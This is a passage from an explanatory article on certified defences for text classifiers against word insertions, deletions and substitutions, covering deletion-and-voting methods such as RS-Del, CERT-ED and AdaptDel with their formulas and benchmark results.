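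An inserted word isn't on any of these lists, so the calculation has no range for it. In a real network, the insertion also moves every later word into a position where the proof covered only a different word and its synonyms. One insertion near the start can therefore invalidate the ranges for almost the whole text.

RanMASK, a later method, proves robustness to any substitutions, not only synonyms, by classifying many copies of a text with words masked at random. It also compares texts position by position, so its guarantee covers only Hamming distance. Text-CRS covers some insertions and deletions. But according to the CERT-ED paper, Text-CRS can't guarantee a prediction against even one arbitrary edit if the text has more than two words.

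### Voting on texts with most of the words deleted

RS-Del gives a guarantee for edit distance itself. It makes many copies of the input, deletes each token in each copy independently with the same probability $p$, classifies the shortened copies and takes a vote. It leaves no gaps where it deletes tokens. The method treats the classifier as a black box, but the classifier works much better if it has been trained on texts shortened in the same way.

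This works because edited tokens are usually deleted. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and 95% of the copies of a review are labeled "positive". If an attacker substitutes one word, the new word is missing from 90% of the copies, and these are identical to copies of the original review with the corresponding word deleted. Only the other 10% can get a different label. In the worst case, all of them change from "positive" to "negative", which lowers the "positive" share from 95% to 85%.

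If the attacker substitutes $r$ words, a copy loses all of them with probability $p^r$. The remaining copies, a share of $1 - p^r$, are the only ones whose votes can change. If $\mu$ is the original share of votes for the predicted label, the share after the attack is at least

$$\mu - (1 - p^r) = \mu - 1 + p^r.$$

With $\mu = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, this bound is 0.540 after five edits and 0.481 after six. A label with more than half the votes wins, so no five edits can change the prediction. With $p = 0.5$, the bound is 0.45 after one edit, so the method cannot guarantee the prediction against even a single edit.

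Insertions and deletions need slightly different arguments, but neither helps the attacker as much as substitution:

- If the attacker inserts $r$ words, a share $p^r$ of the copies lose all of them. These are ordinary random copies of the original text, so a share $\mu$ of them vote for the original label. The total is at least $p^r \mu$, which guarantees the example against six insertions.
- If the attacker deletes $r$ words, the copies of the original that happen to lack those words are distributed like copies of the shorter text. They make up a share $p^r$ of all copies. Even if every wrong vote came from them, the wrong share among them would be at most $(1-\mu)/p^r$. This stays below one half for up to 21 deletions.

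Huang and colleagues prove that $\mu - 1 + p^r$ is a lower bound for any mixture of $r$ edits. Their proof uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, because those are the tokens that both sets of copies can share. The paper's table of formulas counts the edits that turn the altered text back into the one being certified, so the attacker's insertions appear there as deletions, and deletions as insertions.

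A method based only on deletion also protects against insertions, because randomly deleting tokens makes two nearby texts produce mostly the same copies, even when the texts differ in length. The random changes therefore don't have to imitate the attacker's edits.

A text of 200 words has $2^{200}$ possible copies, which is too many to classify, so the method samples some of them and calculates a lower limit for $\mu$ at a chosen confidence level. In its text experiments, *CERT-ED* uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate the certificate at 95% confidence, so a certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

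### The price of heavy deletion

Even a unanimous vote has a limit. If $\mu = 1$, the bound is $p^r$, so the certificate can't exceed $\log 0.5 / \log p$ edits however good the classifier is. This table gives the number of edits for several deletion rates, along with the average number of words left in a news item of 38 words and a film review of 231 words:

| Deletion rate | Edits certified at 95% of the vote | Edits certified at almost 100% | Words left of 38 | Words left of 231 |
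|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 19 | 116 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 | 8 | 46 |
| 90% | 5 | 6 | 4 | 23 |
| 95% | 11 | 13 | 2 | 12 |
| 99% | 59 | 68 | 0.4 | 2 |

A large certificate requires deleting nearly everything, so the method suits long inputs best. Huang and colleagues first applied RS-Del to malware detection, where the input is a program file and the tokens are bytes. On one collection of files, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered the detector's accuracy only from 98.9% to 96.5%. The median certificate was 137 bytes, almost the maximum of 138. This is about 0.06% of the file size, so a typical file still had more than a thousand bytes left after the deletion. At a deletion rate of 99.9%, the median certificate rose to 688 bytes and accuracy fell to 83.7%. On a second, harder collection, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

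The same study adjusts the voting threshold to the attacker's likely aim. Malware writers want their files to pass as harmless, but hardly anyone wants a harmless file blocked. If the detector flags a file when far fewer than half of its copies look malicious, the attacker has to change many more votes. This raised the median certificate for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. By the formula above, that requires a threshold of about 5%. Certificates for harmless files shrink, because a file now needs about 95% of the vote to pass as harmless. A spam filter could lower its threshold in the same way.

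*CERT-ED* applies the method to words and extends it to more than two labels. With several labels, the winner may have less than half the votes, so the certificate compares it with the runner-up. If the runner-up's share is $\mu'$, then $r$ edits can lower the winner to $\mu - 1 + p^r$ and raise the runner-up to $\mu' + 1 - p^r$. The winner stays ahead as long as

$$p^r > \frac{2 + \mu' - \mu}{2}.$$

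At a deletion rate of 90%, a lead of 55% to 15% is enough to certify two edits, but a rule that required a majority would certify none.

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED with RoBERTa as the underlying classifier. The table shows accuracy on ordinary texts, followed by the median number of certified word edits. AG News items average 38 words, and texts in the other two collections average about 230.

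| Deletion rate | AG News (topics) | IMDB (sentiment) | SpamAssassin (spam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 94.8% | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| 50% | 94.8%, 0 edits | 94.3%, 0 edits | 98.2%, 0 edits |
| 80% | 93.3%, 2 edits | 89.6%, 1 edit | 97.8%, 3 edits |
| 90% | 91.7%, 3 edits | 88.3%, 2 edits | 97.8%, 6 edits |
| 95% | 87.8%, 3 edits | 85.6%, 3 edits | 97.8%, 10 edits |
| 99% | 25.1%, 0 edits | 68.0%, 6 edits | 84.2%, 25 edits |

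Deleting half the words doesn't reduce accuracy, but it provides no certified robustness, as the formula predicts. On AG News, the classifier still does surprisingly well with four words out of 38, presumably because a few words are often enough to identify a topic. With 99% deleted, about two-thirds of the copies of a typical item contain no words, and accuracy falls to 25%, the same as guessing among four topics.

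The certificates cover only a few edits, but they can rule out many of the attacks that work on an undefended model, because those attacks also make few edits. CLARE changed about 6% of the tokens in news items, or two to three words out of 38, and CERT-ED's median certificate on AG News is three words. VL-Attack needed to change about 1.3% of the word pieces in a film review, or about three in 231, while the median certificate for IMDB is two or three words, depending on the deletion rate. In one example in the paper, CLARE made a spam email look legitimate to an undefended model by inserting two words. CERT-ED labels the altered email as spam with a certificate of three edits, which also covers the original email, since it is only two deletions away.

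The main practical drawback is that each certificate takes 5,000 classifications. The copies are short, which makes each classification faster. *AdaptDel* later measured CERT-ED at about 3 to 5 seconds per text on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 9 to 15 seconds for RanMASK, whose copies keep their full length. Running 5,000 classifications per text is manageable with RoBERTa, but it would be expensive with a large language model billed per query.

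### How the certified models do against real attacks

A certificate gives a minimum, and a model may resist many more edits than it guarantees. Huang and colleagues ran five attacks on 1,000 test texts from each dataset, with the defenses deleting or masking at a rate of 90%. BAE-I is the version of BAE that inserts words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. The table shows accuracy under attack for an undefended model, RanMASK and CERT-ED, in that order.

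| Attack | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.5%, 91.7%, 92.0% | 94.8%, 86.9%, 87.9% |
| CLARE | 29.5%, 77.3%, 67.9% | 50.3%, 85.5%, 82.3% |
| BAE-I | 58.5%, 79.6%, 78.1% | 28.1%, 81.9%, 71.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 29.0%, 45.1%, 54.4% | 9.2%, 52.4%, 55.3% |
| TextFooler | 22.1%, 48.5%, 56.1% | 8.0%, 53.0%, 54.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 43.5%, 47.7%, 56.9% | 30.0%, 45.9%, 49.9% |

Both defences help a lot, but their relative strengths are the reverse of what you would expect from their certificates. RanMASK, which has no guarantee against insertions, did better than CERT-ED against the two attacks that insert words, while CERT-ED did better against the attacks that keep the number of words fixed.

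Huang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit on attacks. They stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. CERT-ED classifies about three times as fast as RanMASK, so CLARE could make more queries to it within the limit. On AG News, CLARE made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK, which made the attack on CERT-ED stronger. This probably explains much of CLARE's result, although a test with equal numbers of queries would have been more convincing.

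The ten-minute time limit also makes both defences look better than they are. A defended model had to classify 100 shortened or masked copies of the text for each query, so an attacker could make far fewer queries in that time than against the undefended model. On a collection of satirical and genuine news articles averaging 385 words, every CLARE attack on the defended models ran out of time. The models' accuracy under attack therefore equals their ordinary accuracy, and it doesn't show how well they would withstand an attacker with more time.

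### Deleting more from longer texts

A single deletion rate has to serve texts of very different lengths. At 90%, a review of 920 words keeps 92 words on average, far more than a classifier is likely to need, while its certificate can't exceed six edits. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate grow with the length $n$ of the text:

$$p(n) = \max\!\left(p_0,\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

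Here $p_0$ is a minimum rate and $k$ is roughly the number of words to keep. For IMDB with $p_0 = 90\%$, they set $k$ to 23. This gives the following rates and limits, where the last column assumes a nearly unanimous vote and an attacker who only substitutes words:

| Words in the review | Deletion rate | Words left on average | Most edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 6 |
| 230 | 90% | 23 | 6 |
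| 460 | 95% | 23 | 13 |
| 920 | 97.5% | 23 | 27 |

Insertions and deletions make the proof harder because they change the length and therefore the deletion rate. One insertion in a 460-word review raises the rate from 95% to about 95.01%. This makes every copy slightly more or less likely, so the earlier argument no longer applies exactly.

A higher deletion rate makes long copies rarer and short ones more common. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the votes for the predicted label came from the copies whose probability falls most. The bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and how many words they share, so AdaptDel doesn't have to examine individual texts. It tries every way to split $r$ edits among substitutions, insertions and deletions, and increases $r$ until one of them might change the prediction. For 13 edits there are only 105 combinations, and this step takes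 less than 5% of the running time.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length. For each group, it uses the training data to find how many words to keep to get the largest certificates while keeping certified accuracy at or above a chosen level. The table gives accuracy on ordinary texts and the mean number of certified edits. LUN is a collection of reliable and unreliable news articles, and the Yelp task here is to predict a rating from one to five stars.

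| Dataset | No defence | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, at least 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 edits | 57.0%, 0.99 edits | 56.2%, 0.77 edits |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 edits | 88.0%, 2.86 edits | 88.1%, 2.77 edits |
| SpamAssassin | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 edits | 97.7%, 6.25 edits | 96.9%, 12.35 edits |
| LUN | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 edits | 97.9%, 5.65 edits | 95.1%, 10.69 edits |

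AdaptDel improves the mean certificate by 14% to 32%. AdaptDel+ more than doubles it on spam and unreliable news but hardly changes it on Yelp. Star ratings seem especially hard to certify, since on Yelp every method loses more than ten points of accuracy and certifies less than one edit on average.

The paper's main claim is that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate grows by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That amounts to only about five more certified edits, since each additional edit adds six or seven orders of magnitude in CERT-ED's results.

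Much of the gain also comes from deleting more words overall rather than from adapting to length. On SpamAssassin, AdaptDel+ covers 34 orders of magnitude more texts than CERT-ED with a 90% deletion rate. Raising CERT-ED's fixed rate to 95% gains 28 of those 34 orders, with slightly higher accuracy than AdaptDel+. On LUN, the 95% rate gains about 24 of 29 orders. These figures are medians, which can hide improvements on the longest texts, and Huang and colleagues find larger gains among the longest quarter. Adapting to length therefore seems worthwhile when lengths vary widely, but it is worth first checking whether a fixed rate could be higher.

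### Bounding the effect of a single edit

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) certify robustness to character edits without taking a vote. They limit how much one edit can change the classifier's output. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant. If one edit can change the gap between the top two scores by at most $L$, then $r$ edits can change it by at most $rL$, so the prediction can't change if the gap is larger than $rL$. For example, if the gap is 2.5 and $L = 1$, the prediction is safe against any two edits.

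It is difficult to find a useful value of $L$ when an edit can shift the rest of the text. This is easier for convolutional networks, which process a text through a short sliding window. Suppose the window covers five characters and the network adds up its outputs over all positions. Inserting a character in the middle of a long text breaks four of the old windows and creates five new ones. The other windows contain the same characters as before, so shifting them by one place doesn't change the sum. In a transformer such as BERT, every token can influence every other, so the effect of an insertion is much harder to contain.

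This kind of certificate doesn't need thousands of copies or random sampling, but it only works for convolutional networks. According to Huang and colleagues, its accuracy is also considerably lower than that of deletion and voting, and its guarantees are considerably smaller. But the two approaches count edits differently. CERT-ED and AdaptDel count edited words, so changing one letter of a word counts as one edit, and so does changing every letter. Splitting "movie" into "mo vie" counts as two edits, a substitution and an insertion.

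### Edits that should change the answer

All these certificates guarantee that the label stays the same for *every* text within the stated distance, including texts whose correct label is different. If a classifier labels "The movie is good" positive with a certificate of one edit, it is also certain to label "The movie is not good" positive, which is a mistake. Huang and colleagues make the same point with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which are one substitution apart.

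A larger certificate is therefore not always better. IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails are about equally long, but at a 90% deletion rate the median certificate is two edits for the reviews and six for the emails. Sentiment can depend on a single adjective, so the IMDB certificates may be smaller partly because the classifier correctly responds to important words. Six edits are much less likely to change whether an email is spam.

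Certificates based on edit distance also don't cover many changes that preserve meaning. Moving an eight-word clause from the end of a sentence to the beginning can keep the meaning, but it may take 16 edits, far more than most of these certificates allow. An attacker who paraphrases the whole text is also outside the guarantee.

The synonym certificates of Jia and colleagues largely avoid the problem of changed labels because they cover only substitutions on a pre-approved list. A similar list for insertions would be harder to write, because the effect of an inserted word depends on the sentence around it. Adding "really" before "good" strengthens the praise in "The movie is good" but softens the criticism in "The movie is not good."
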